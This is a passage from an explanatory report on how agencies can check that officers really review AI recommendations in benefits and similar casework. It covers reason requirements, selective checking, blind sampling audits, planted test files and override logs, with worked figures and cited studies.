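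A checkable explanation can still mislead by omission. If it cites page 4 for the income figure but leaves out page 9, which shows that £300 of that income was a one-off payment that the rules exclude, an officer who checks only page 4 will find support for the wrong answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of an AI's explanation affects how accurately radiologists diagnose. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, were not clearly more accurate. The result is encouraging because the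 radiologists were experienced and the model's mistakes were real.

Some of the improvement may have come from better advice rather than better checking. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its list. With only 20 cases, the experiment can't separate the two effects well. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found only modest gains from explanations in decisions about tutoring. People using the AI were mostly less accurate than the AI alone, because novices relied on it too much and experts too little.

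### Reasons for overriding and reasons for agreeing

Many agencies require a reason only when an official departs from the software. Kentucky's judges and Poland's job centre counsellors worked under such a rule, and Allegheny County's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory screen-in label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight automation bias in cases with that label, though those cases also had the highest scores. If the aim is to prevent unthinking acceptance, such rules put friction in the wrong place, because they make agreement the quickest way to finish a file. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that systems not penalise users for rejecting or questioning suggestions, and extra paperwork is a mild penalty.

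*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 data labellers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, which made rejecting more work than accepting. This half accepted more wrong figures than the other half but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

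One argument for making officers justify overrides is that it deters careless ones. In an earlier example, hurried officers who overrode every recommendation that looked wrong corrected 30 errors and added about 47, leaving 67. If having to write a reason deterred a third of these overrides, both good and bad, about 61 errors would remain, which is still more than the 50 the software makes by itself. Officers who fully checked their suspicions would leave only 20, so it is better to make officers check their suspicions than to discourage them from raising any.

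Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a symmetrical rule, which requires people to justify both accepting and rejecting a suggestion. They gave 129 students at an American university eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references. All the students saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who had to justify each choice accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall.

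This took surprisingly little time. The median time per suggestion rose from about 15 seconds to 37 among students who did not simply accept everything. The result may not carry over fully to casework, because half of the suggestions were flawed and the students had no queue of other work. In the invented office, only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, so an officer would write reasons for agreeing with many correct recommendations before reaching a wrong one.

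The office could ask officers for reasons in several ways. Suppose giving a reason takes one minute, and officers override 50 recommendations a day and accept 950.

| When the office requires a reason | Minutes a day | Average cost of agreeing | Average cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 50 | None | 60 seconds |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Every override and a random 10% of agreements | 145 | 6 seconds | 60 seconds |
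| A random 10% of all decisions | 100 | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |

Asking for reasons in a random 10% of all decisions takes little time and favours neither agreeing nor overriding, but it would leave about 45 overrides a day unexplained, and the office could learn most about its software from those. A good compromise would be to make overrides quicker to explain. If an officer could choose a ground from a list and add one line in 15 seconds, the office could require this for every override and a full reason for a random 10% of agreements. This would take about 108 minutes a day in total, and explaining an agreement would take only nine seconds less, on average, than explaining an override. The software should ask for the reason after the officer has entered her decision, so that she can't tell beforehand which agreements she will have to explain, and it must let her reopen the file if she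 finds she has no reason.

However, Tao and colleagues tested a requirement to give reasons for every decision, and a one-in-ten chance of having to give a reason might not work as well.

### How friction wears off

An officer who gets a prompt with each of her 50 daily cases will see it about 11,000 times in a 220-day working year. She may become so used to it that she responds without thinking, which psychologists call habituation. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure habituation. Participants in the meal experiment spent about 15 minutes on it, and Tao and colleagues' students judged only eight suggestions.

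Even so, some of the students were already writing empty reasons. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague, such as "worth adding", and some students repeated the AI's argument for the change. Several rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary", which was the right decision but didn't show that they had thought about it. An agency should therefore not let its software draft the officer's reason or offer an explanation she can copy.

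Prompts that need a different answer for each file should stay effective for longer. An officer can paste "evidence reviewed" into every box, but she has to find the payslip to type in its total. The software can then compare her figure with the one it used, and a mismatch would immediately reveal a possible error.

Friction cannot give officers knowledge they lack. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An officer who doesn't know that the benefit rules exclude holiday pay won't notice that the AI has wrongly counted it, even if she has to wait before accepting the recommendation.

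Friction also won't work well if officers' targets reward speed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to the incentives in AI-assisted work, and reports that changing those incentives reduced over-reliance among 180 participants. The design of the incentive evidently matters, because a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants in Beck and colleagues' study made no meaningful difference. For a benefits office, the obvious change is to lower the quota. If the office adds two minutes of friction to each file and still expects 50 files a day, officers have to take that time from reading.

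### Slowing down only some cases

Two extra minutes on all 1,000 cases would take 2,000 of the office's 7,200 minutes, leaving an average of 5.2 minutes per case for everything else. Using the same step on a selected 10% of cases would take 200 minutes and leave an average of 7 minutes per case.

How the office selects cases then matters a great deal. Suppose it can measure its software's confidence in each recommendation, and the 100 least certain recommendations contain 20 of the day's 50 errors. Suppose also that officers would otherwise miss every error, that a two-minute step leads them to catch 24% (borrowing the effect size from Tao and colleagues' experiment), and that they add no new errors.

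| Use of officers' time | Minutes a day | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute step on all 1,000 cases | 2,000 | 12 | About 170 |
| Two-minute step on the 100 least certain | 200 | About 5 | About 40 |
| Full check of the 100 least certain | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Full check of 100 random cases | 2,000 | 5 | 400 |

On these assumptions, an office with 2,000 minutes to spare should fully check its uncertain cases instead of adding a small step to every file. This would no longer hold if the software's confidence predicted errors poorly and the 100 uncertain cases contained fewer than 12 errors.

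Officers may also prefer a selective approach. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, although the workshops did not measure whether they caught more errors that way.

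*Who Should I Trust* (2023) went further by adapting the procedure to how likely the person and the AI each were to be right about a given case. This reduced people's over-trust in the AI without making them trust it too little. To copy this procedure, an agency would need good data on each officer's accuracy, and the bail research suggests such estimates can be very imprecise.

The office could also select decisions by stakes instead of confidence, for example by slowing down decisions about a family's whole income but not small adjustments. Another option is to slow down every refusal, whether the officer was following the software or overriding it. This would protect claimants from the worst harm without favouring the recommendation, but it would make payment the easier answer and do nothing about wrongful payments. It could also take a lot of time. If 300 of the day's decisions were refusals,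 spending two minutes on each would take 10 hours.

The main objection to selecting only some cases is that the others may pass unchecked. In the example, 30 errors lie among the 900 higher-confidence recommendations, and some of these will be the hardest to notice, such as a misread payslip that produced a plausible income. Officers may also assume that a file is safe because no prompt appears, much as the students in Skitka's simulator did when their aid gave no prompt.

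The office can reduce this risk by adding the step to 50 random files from the other 900, which would take 100 minutes a day, and not telling officers why a prompt has appeared. Officers could then no longer use the presence or absence of a prompt to judge whether a file has a problem. Checks after the decision could show how many errors the selection was missing. Under the ICO's draft, officers would still have to assess the 850 files without a prompt.

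## Sampling audits and planted test cases

An office that fully checks only some of its files can use a sampling audit to find out what is going wrong in the others. Reviewers re-examine a selected fraction of decided cases to estimate how often the office makes mistakes and what kinds it makes.

Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling audits. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), whose writers advised the US government on quality assurance, argues that when an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals leave many of them undetected. Appeals also miss wrongful payments, because the claimants who receive them have no reason to complain.

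An office also cannot learn its error rate by testing the software alone, because officers may correct the software's mistakes or add their own. In the Colorado trial, reviewers found the question-drafting model's unedited drafts promising, but Magesh and colleagues found no clear improvement in the work of adjudicators who used the model.

### Deciding the file again

The office should pick cases at random from everything it decided that month, including approvals made in ten seconds. A reviewer then decides each case again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation, any AI summary or the officer's decision. This blind re-decision guards against the reviewer being drawn towards an existing answer, as the physicians who judged heart sounds were. If reviewers who could see the first decision missed two errors in five, the office would measure a 5% error rate as 3%.

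Once the reviewer has answered, someone compares that answer with the software's and the officer's. These comparisons show how often the software was wrong, what share of its errors officers caught, and how many correct recommendations officers overrode.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the audit's result more than one might expect. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers misjudge 2% of files. They will wrongly dispute 1.9% of all decisions and correctly dispute another 4.9%, so the audit will report an error rate of 6.8%. The remedy is to send every disagreement to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer.

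Reviewers also need agreed categories of error, such as a misread document, a missing document or a misapplied rule, and should separate wrong outcomes from faulty paperwork. In Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, improper payments often result from administrative or paperwork problems, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*.

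The office must correct the wrong cases it finds, but this helps few people directly. In a month of 21 working days, the invented benefits office receives 21,000 recommendations, of which 1,050 are wrong, and a sample of a few hundred might contain 23 of those. The office can help more people by finding what caused the errors. If eight of the 23 involve people with two jobs, it can search its records for every such claim and re-examine them all.

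An agency should also decide in advance what happens when errors exceed a limit. In the United States, the consequences can be financial. Congress set a threshold of 6% for payment errors in SNAP, the food assistance programme, and USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. KFF reports that states will have to pay part of SNAP benefit costs depending on their error rates, and that from October 2029 the federal government must reduce Medicaid funding for states whose eligibility error rate exceeds 3%. Such penalties make managers pay attention to errors. But if the limit covers only payment errors, an agency has a reason to refuse doubtful claims, because a refusal can't result in a wrong payment, so there should be a separate limit for wrongful refusals.

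A limit must also allow for random variation between samples. If the invented office's true error rate were 5% and its limit 6%, the error rate in a monthly sample of 457 cases would exceed the limit by chance about one month in six. It would be sensible for the office to check a second, larger sample first. If that confirmed the problem, the office could suspend recommendations for the affected type of claim until someone had found the fault.

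### How American states check unemployment claims

The United States has audited unemployment insurance in roughly this way for decades. Each state draws a random sample of its payments every week, and trained investigators reconstruct the claims from information they verified. The US Department of Labor (2023) calls these investigators independent, though they work for the state whose decisions they check. They record the cause of each error and who was responsible for it. The ten states with the smallest workloads sample 360 payments a year and the others sample 480, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*.

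National data on payments go back to January 1988, but the programme began to cover denied claims only in August 2001, so for more than 13 years it could detect wrongful payments but not wrongful denials. States now sample 150 denials a year of each of three types: those based on past earnings, on how the job ended, and on continuing conditions such as availability for work. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, notes that participation is mandatory and that the department aims to find system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors.

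The denials are harder to investigate. In the 2024 figures, investigators did not interview the claimant in about half of the sampled denials, compared with a fifth of the payments. They still completed 98% of the cases by using other sources. But sometimes only the claimant can explain why a denial was wrong, so the audit may miss some wrongful denials.

A separate quarterly review scores how adjudicators reached their decisions. Under the 2012 edition of the US Department of Labor handbook for this review, large states sample at least 100 decisions a quarter and small states 60. Reviewers award points for the facts the adjudicator gathered from the claimant, the employer and others, for applying the law correctly, and for the written decision. A case passes with 95 points out of 100, and a state meets the standard if 75% of its cases pass. An adjudicator who never obtained a critical fact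 loses points for fact-gathering and can also earn at most 30 of the 45 points for law and policy, because reviewers can't be sure the law was applied correctly when the facts are incomplete.

The second reviewer of a case is not allowed to see the first one's scores. If the two cannot agree, a third reviews the file without seeing either set of scores, and the majority decides. However, all of them see the adjudicator's written decision. This is a serious gap for decisions made with AI, because a reviewer who reads a fluent refusal before the evidence can be swayed by it in much the same way as the officer who signed it.

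The handbook's rule on missing files is worth copying, because without one an office could improve its score by losing its worst files. A state that cannot find a sampled file must add another case to the next quarter's sample. If more than 10% of the files in either half of the sample are missing, the quarter's score counts as inconclusive.

An agency using decision support needs to review both whether its officers' decisions are right and how they reach them. In the invented office, an officer who signs every recommendation without reading it will be right 95% of the time, and only a review of how she worked would show that she had gathered no facts.

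The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, first called for statistical quality assurance in 1973 and renewed the advice in December 2021. According to The Regulatory Review, the Conference says agencies may sample at random, select cases with particular characteristics, or review every decision, depending on their size and resources. It advises them to consider whether reviewers should serve permanently or rotate, since reviewers need both expertise and independence, and to disclose how their systems work.

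The Conference's advisers also see promise in using AI to check decisions. The Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of error before the agency issues them. Such a tool can check every case, which no human team could do, but it finds only the types of error its designers listed. If it shares a weakness with the software that made the recommendation, both will miss the same error. People still need to decide a random sample of cases again to find such errors.

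### Why 457 cases are enough for the office

The number of cases an audit needs depends on the error rate and on how precisely the office wants to know it:

cases needed = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if the office repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. To estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, the office needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 457 cases. At 20 minutes each, they take 152 hours, roughly 6% of the 2,520 hours that its 20 officers work in a month.

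The required sample size barely depends on the total number of decisions. An agency making two million decisions a month would still need a random sample of 457. A small random sample is more informative than a large hand-picked one. The Home Office checked 203 asylum interview summaries, and 45 failed. If it had drawn them at random, the check would have estimated the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many thousands of summaries the tool had produced.

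Lower error rates take more cases to measure usefully. If officers cut the error rate to 2%, a two-point margin would be useless because the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 4%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take 753 cases. If the software were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the original 457 cases would contain two or three wrong recommendations, too few to reveal any pattern.

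The sample is also of very little use for judging individual officers. It includes about 23 cases per officer, and on average only one of those had a wrong recommendation. Around six of the 20 officers would have no wrong recommendations in their sample. An officer who catches every error and one who catches none would typically differ by a single case, so ranking officers on these results would mostly reflect luck. Even for the whole office, a 60% catch rate estimated from the 23 or so wrong recommendations would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points.

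### Sampling more refusals

A simple random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Suppose that 300 of the office's 1,000 daily decisions are refusals and 30 of those are wrong, while 20 of the 700 payments are wrong. A random sample of 460 decisions would include about 138 refusals, enough to estimate their 10% error rate to within five percentage points. If the office instead sampled 230 refusals and 230 payments, that margin would fall to just under four points, with the same number of cases to review.

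The office must then reweight the results, because refusals make up half of this sample but only 30% of decisions. Say the reviewers find 23 errors among the refusals (10%) and seven among the payments (3%). Counting all 30 errors together would give 6.5%, which is too high. The right calculation multiplies each rate by its true share of decisions:

overall error rate = (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 3%) = 5.1%

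The same method works for claims on which the software reports low confidence, or for any other group that seems risky. It fails if any group has no chance of being sampled. An office that never sampled its high-confidence payments could not correct for this with weights, because it would have no error rate for those payments.

### Planted cases

Ordinary work contains too few wrong recommendations to show how well an individual officer catches errors. The office can add more by putting planted cases, which are test files with known answers, in her queue. Estimating a 70% catch rate to within 15 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 36 wrong recommendations (3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.0225). To find that many through the random audit, the office would have to re-decide about 720 of each officer's cases if 5% of recommendations are wrong.

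| Method | Files per officer | Wrong recommendations among them | Hours for the whole office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit | 23 | About 1 | 152 |
| Audit large enough to measure each officer | 720 | 36 | 4,800 |
| Planted cases | 36 | 36 | 86 |

*The last row counts officers' time at 7.2 minutes a file and leaves out the work of preparing the files.*

Each wrong recommendation the audit finds can become a planted test case once someone has changed the names and details. These cases contain errors the software has made, but they will lack any kind of error the audit has not yet found, so the office should add some cases with invented errors.

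Some planted files should carry correct recommendations, or an officer could score 100% by overriding everything. Even 36 cases per officer support only rough judgements. If all 20 officers had a true catch rate of 70%, their scores would typically range from about 56% to 84% by chance.

### Threat images at airports

Airport security has used planted tests for more than two decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that randomly displayed fictional guns and other threats to baggage screeners and recorded their responses. This technique, called threat image projection, produced the data for the studies of tired screeners described earlier.

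Early results showed that easy tests can be poor measures of individual performance. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) followed 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months. The screeners caught nearly all the projected threats, so their scores hardly differed, and a screener's results in one period predicted the next too weakly to support individual assessment. A harder set of images for checked baggage worked much better. Half of those test images showed harmless bags, so the airport could also measure false alarms.

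The best evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. If the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Where a score has consequences for the screener, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

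Those numbers depend on how much screeners differ, so they do not transfer directly to caseworkers. Still, they suggest that 36 planted files are too few to decide anyone's pay. If planted files made up 3% of an officer's work, roughly the share of bags with a projected threat at that airport, the officer would need almost seven months to see 214 of them.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find these items, so the scores reflected real ability. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. The catch rate on planted cases is therefore more reliable for comparing one quarter with the next than for estimating how many real errors officers catch.

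Scores on the projected images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data were not enough to tell which. A benefits office would face the same problem sooner, because officers talk to one another and a memorable file is easier to recognise than an X-ray of a knife. The office would have to retire its test files often, starting with the ones every officer catches.

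Besides measuring how well officers check recommendations, planted cases may help them keep checking well. They make errors less rare and give officers feedback, which counteracts two of the conditions that make checking deteriorate. With software that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, an officer would see about five real errors a month. Adding 12 planted ones would bring the total to about 17, giving her more than three times as much practice. The risk is that she comes to see every oddity as a test. Buser and colleagues note a similar risk for screeners, who may assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no projected threat.

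### Deceiving staff and taking their time

The method involves some deception, because an officer working on a planted file believes that a claimant is waiting for the result. The office can avoid most of the objection to this by telling staff that it plants cases, how many it plants, and how it uses the scores, and by concealing only which files are planted. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport was monitoring them with projected images. Officers who know about the tests may check more carefully, but if the testing is permanent, claimants also benefit from that extra care.

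How to use the scores is more contentious. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results. In a benefits office, penalties based on 36 files would punish officers for bad luck. They would also encourage officers to override recommendations whenever they were unsure, which would harm claimants whom the system had correctly recommended paying. The office would do better to use the scores to judge its own procedures, and to offer training to officers whose scores stay low over several rounds.

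Planted test cases must not affect real people. If an office attaches a wrong recommendation to a live claim and then fails to correct it, a family could lose its income. Closed files with altered details are safer, though they may seem less realistic. The software must still intercept the decision before it triggers a payment or a letter, and the office needs a plan for when an officer tries to call a fictional employer.

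Planted cases also take time away from real work. At airports, a screener who spots a projected threat has to examine the bag again without it. In the invented office, 36 planted files per officer would take 86 hours in total, enough time to handle 720 real claims. That is about 1% of the officers' work over a quarter. This seems a reasonable use of time to find out whether officers do any real checking in the other 99%, though claimants in a backlog may reasonably want to know what the office did with the results.

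### Why audits do not break the rule on spot checks

The ICO's draft rule against relying on ad hoc spot checks does not rule out sampling audits. The rule concerns who made each decision, while an audit measures how well the whole system of software and officers works. Decisions that officers signed unread would remain solely automated even if an audit found no errors. If officers properly assessed every file, an audit would not change the legal status of their decisions, but it would give the office evidence that the assessments worked.

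If the office audited about 22 decisions a day before sending them out, the reviewer's answer would count as human involvement in those cases, and the office could correct any mistake before it harmed anyone. The other 978 decisions would still depend on what their officers had done.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American courts adopt "deference to audit", under which judges would check that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the caseload. This makes sense when someone challenges the system as a whole, but it would be a poor answer to a claimant who says that her own refusal was wrong, because an audit showing 95% accuracy cannot establish whether her case is among the other 5%.

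## Override logs and what an override rate can show

An audit can show the invented benefits office how many of its decisions are wrong, but not whether the officers who signed them had opened the payslips. To find that out, the office needs an override log, a case-by-case record of what the software recommended, what the officer decided, and why. Despite its name, the log should cover agreements as fully as overrides, because an officer who approves a recommendation without reading the case is agreeing with the software. The ICO already tells organisations, in draft guidance, to record how a human took part in a decision.

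### What to record

| Field | What it helps the office detect |
|---|---|
| Model version | A change in errors or overrides after an update |
| Output exactly as displayed | Faulty or incomplete advice |
| Evidence opened | Approvals by officers who never looked at the document that mattered |
| Time spent | Approvals faster than anyone could read the file |
| Any decision made before seeing the advice | Officers who give up a right answer |
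| Final decision | Officers who never disagree, or who depart from the software in only one direction |
| Reason | A recurring fault, such as counting holiday pay as income |
| Later result on audit or appeal | Which overrides and agreements were right |

The office should store the output as the officer saw it, even if someone later corrects it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny County's faulty risk scores because they had both the score shown to the worker and the score the tool should have displayed. If they had had only the corrected scores, a worker who rejected a faulty score would have seemed to agree with the tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers AI agents that need a person's approval to act, also calls for evidence of what the screen showed the reviewer about the consequences. For a benefits officer, that might be how much money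 a family would lose.

Review time is most informative when combined with a record of which evidence the officer opened. A 40-second approval may be fine if the officer spoke to the claimant's employer that morning. But if she approved the case that quickly without opening the only document that proves the claimant's income, she probably did not check the income.

Logging the model version lets the office compare decisions before and after an update. Caputo proposes that agencies record when and why a model changed, and give notice if an update shifts outcomes, such as the share of disability claims approved, by more than a preset amount. Override rates alone are a poor way to detect a decline in accuracy, because inattentive officers will approve recommendations at the same rate even if the new version makes twice as many mistakes. The office should therefore also run the same test cases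 through both versions.

To check whether groups are treated differently, the office can link the log to claimants' characteristics. It should compare catch rates rather than override rates, because override rates can also differ if the software makes more mistakes about one group than another. If a year of audits finds 80 wrong recommendations to refuse in each of two groups, and officers had corrected 48 in the first and 24 in the second, then they protected claimants in the second group half as often. This analysis may need data on ethnicity or nationality, which the office should keep separately and use only for this purpose.

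A summary tool like the one at the Disclosure and Barring Service may produce no overrides to record, so the most useful log entry would be which source documents the caseworker opened after reading the summary.

### Whether a low override rate means rubber-stamping

Green writes that if a human rarely overrides an algorithm, the process is nearly solely automated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that builds and tests software, makes the stronger claim that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing", even if the process document says otherwise.

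That is right only if the operator has handled enough wrong recommendations. An officer in the invented office handles 50 recommendations a day, or 1,050 a month, and 5% of them are wrong. If she caught 60% of the errors and never overrode a correct recommendation, she would have no overrides on about one day in five. Over a month she would average about 31, so a month without any would be strong evidence that she was catching almost nothing. If only 0.5% of recommendations were wrong, an officer who caught 20% of the errors would have no overrides in about one month in three.

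A low but nonzero override rate is harder to interpret. In this illustration, four offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a day and log 10 overrides, all correct.

| Why overrides are rare | Wrong recommendations | Typical review time | Officers' own answers that differ from the software's | Outcomes that differ from the first recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate | 10 | 20 minutes | 10 | 10 |
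| Officers have no time | 50 | 2 minutes | They don't form one | 10 |
| Officers fear their supervisors | 50 | 20 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| Officers don't record their overrides | 50 | 20 minutes | 50 | 50 |

The number of wrong recommendations has to come from blind audits, and the officers' own answers have to come from cases they decide before seeing the advice. The last column compares the software's first recommendation with what the agency paid. It uses the first recommendation because an officer can alter the inputs until the software gives the answer she wants, and the final recommendation then matches her decision.

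Fear of a manager's reaction is the hardest explanation to establish, because an officer who abandons her own correct answer may instead trust the software more than herself, as the physicians judging heart sounds seem to have done. The office could ask officers anonymously, but a better test would be to let half the teams, chosen at random, override without a supervisor seeing it, and compare their catch rate with the other teams' rate. The office could test the effect of time in the same way, by giving some officers fewer files.

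Counsellors in Polish job centres changed only 0.58% of the computed profiles. The accuracy of the profiles is the least likely explanation for this low rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the algorithm misapplied a psychometric model, and that its formula reflected prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. They did not count how many profiles were wrong, but such a tool is unlikely to have been right more than 99% of the time.

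The other three explanations have some support. Interviews averaged about five minutes. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors could also steer the result through the answers they entered, which a count of changed profiles would miss. The published figures can't show how much each explanation contributed. It would have helped to have a record of the answers that counsellors altered before the final calculation, or a comparison between offices that banned changes and offices that allowed them.

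A higher override rate would not necessarily have been better for unemployed people either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that the ministry's training materials allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Counsellors may therefore have made some of the changes because they distrusted the person rather than the software.

### Monitoring speed and agreement

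Caputo proposes that agencies randomly audit officials' responses to find officials who approve recommendations too fast to have checked them. Agencies could also monitor override rates. If an official never overrides the software, or seems to override it at random, Caputo would treat that as evidence of no meaningful oversight.

Speed is the easier of these to judge, because the agency doesn't need to know which recommendations were wrong. Random overriding is harder to spot, since officers with the same override rate can be very good or very bad at finding errors. A reviewer could test for it in just under seven hours by deciding 20 of an officer's overridden cases again without seeing the earlier answers. If the officer had overridden at random, about one of the 20 overrides would be right, compared with 16 in the skilled group from the earlier example. The test doesn't cover errors the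 officer let through, so the office would still need planted cases.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends similar measures, including how long staff spend on reviews and why they reject outputs. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and says agencies should combine the figures with qualitative reviews of cases. An unusual figure for an officer is best treated as a reason to read some of their files.

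Managers may turn the override rate into a target, which can increase errors. Suppose officers in the invented office correctly override 20 recommendations a day and miss 30 errors. A manager notices that the software is wrong in 5% of cases and demands that officers override 5% of recommendations. To comply, they override another 30 at random. On average, about one of these overrides corrects an error and 29 create new ones, so daily errors rise from 30 to about 58.

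According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations from IPIC, its tool for prioritising immigration cases, and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. But the tool's design favours acceptance. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* reports that caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. A log of their reasons would therefore cover only rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for both, and auditing a sample of acceptances for rubber-stamping.

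Officers can also fake the time they spend on a file. An officer who leaves each file open for seven minutes while she answers emails will have the same logged times as a colleague who reads for seven minutes. The office can make this harder by recording which pages she opened and asking her to type in a figure from the evidence. It can also check whether the times add up to more than a working day. If an officer logs 20 minutes of separate work on each of 50 files in a 360-minute day, her total is an impossible 1,000 minutes. Planted cases are the best protection, because leaving a file open doesn't help an officer catch the errors in it.

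Recorded reasons may be no more reliable. Caputo points out that officials, like AI systems, can give explanations that do not reflect what drove the decision. An officer might override on a hunch, then look for a document to support it. This is less worrying if the document shows that the recommendation was wrong, because the claimant still gets the right result. If the officer cites a page she never opened, the reason deserves much less trust. The software should save her reason when she decides and date any later additions, so that nobody can improve the explanation after an appeal has succeeded.

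The most serious objection is that a log like this puts staff under surveillance. It would record every document an officer opened, how long she took and every time she disagreed with the software. A log meant to measure overrides can therefore discourage them, as the on-screen warning to Poland's counsellors probably did.

Managers may also use the data to press staff to work faster. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and wrongly demanded money from many welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. The EDPS says many staff processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. If managers of such a scheme had detailed review times, they could easily treat the most careful officers as the slowest.

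Some of this risk comes from who can see the log. The office could give line managers only team totals and have a separate quality team hold the individual records and delete them after a fixed period. Officers should be able to see and correct their own entries. The quality team would look at an officer's records only after a defined trigger, such as a run of approvals too fast for anyone to have read the files, and would read the files before drawing any conclusion. It should then start by asking about the officer's workload, since an officer with 50 files a day can't give each one 20 minutes.

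An office can promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. It can't rule out consequences altogether, because claimants need protection from an officer who approves 200 files in an hour despite having time to review them more carefully.

### What agencies publish

Few agencies seem to publish how often their officers depart from AI advice. The Polish ministry reported an override rate of 0.58%, and researchers have analysed records from American courts and from Allegheny County. The British department in charge of child maintenance told Parliament that it did not hold data on how many cases staff handled with AI's help, so it could hardly calculate an override rate.

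The Home Office says it checks IPIC's data and rules every year using random samples. These checks could reveal a faulty rule, but the Home Office's description does not mention testing how well caseworkers review the recommendations. The ICO let the Home Office withhold parts of the user guides and impact assessment because details of how it prioritises cases could help people evade immigration control. Disclosing the total numbers of accepted and rejected recommendations would carry much less risk, but the requester had not asked for them.

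Even published override totals would not capture all of the software's influence. Privacy International says that a second Home Office tool automatically generates a "harm score", which sets how long a migrant on bail must wear a GPS ankle tag before moving to a device not fitted to the body. If caseworkers do not review the score, they have no override to record.

Transparency registers describe systems more than they describe how people use them. Illingworth notes that the Disclosure and Barring Service's record names the models but gives no accuracy figure. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city's register entry for Avola, the welfare eligibility tool. The entry covers the tool's data, legal basis and complaints procedure, as well as caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. In workshops, eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups helped identify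 dangers that the register alone did not reveal, such as wrongful denials and a decline in the system's performance. The study was small, but override and audit data could partly fill the gap it found.

Canada asks for more, but mostly before a system starts work. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, including some on audit trails. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when no officer has yet used the live system, then publish the final results. They must also update the assessment on a schedule and could add override figures then, but the guidance does not call for them. Caputo's proposed dossier on each system would cover whether reviewers use their discretion in practice, and would become part of the record that courts examine.

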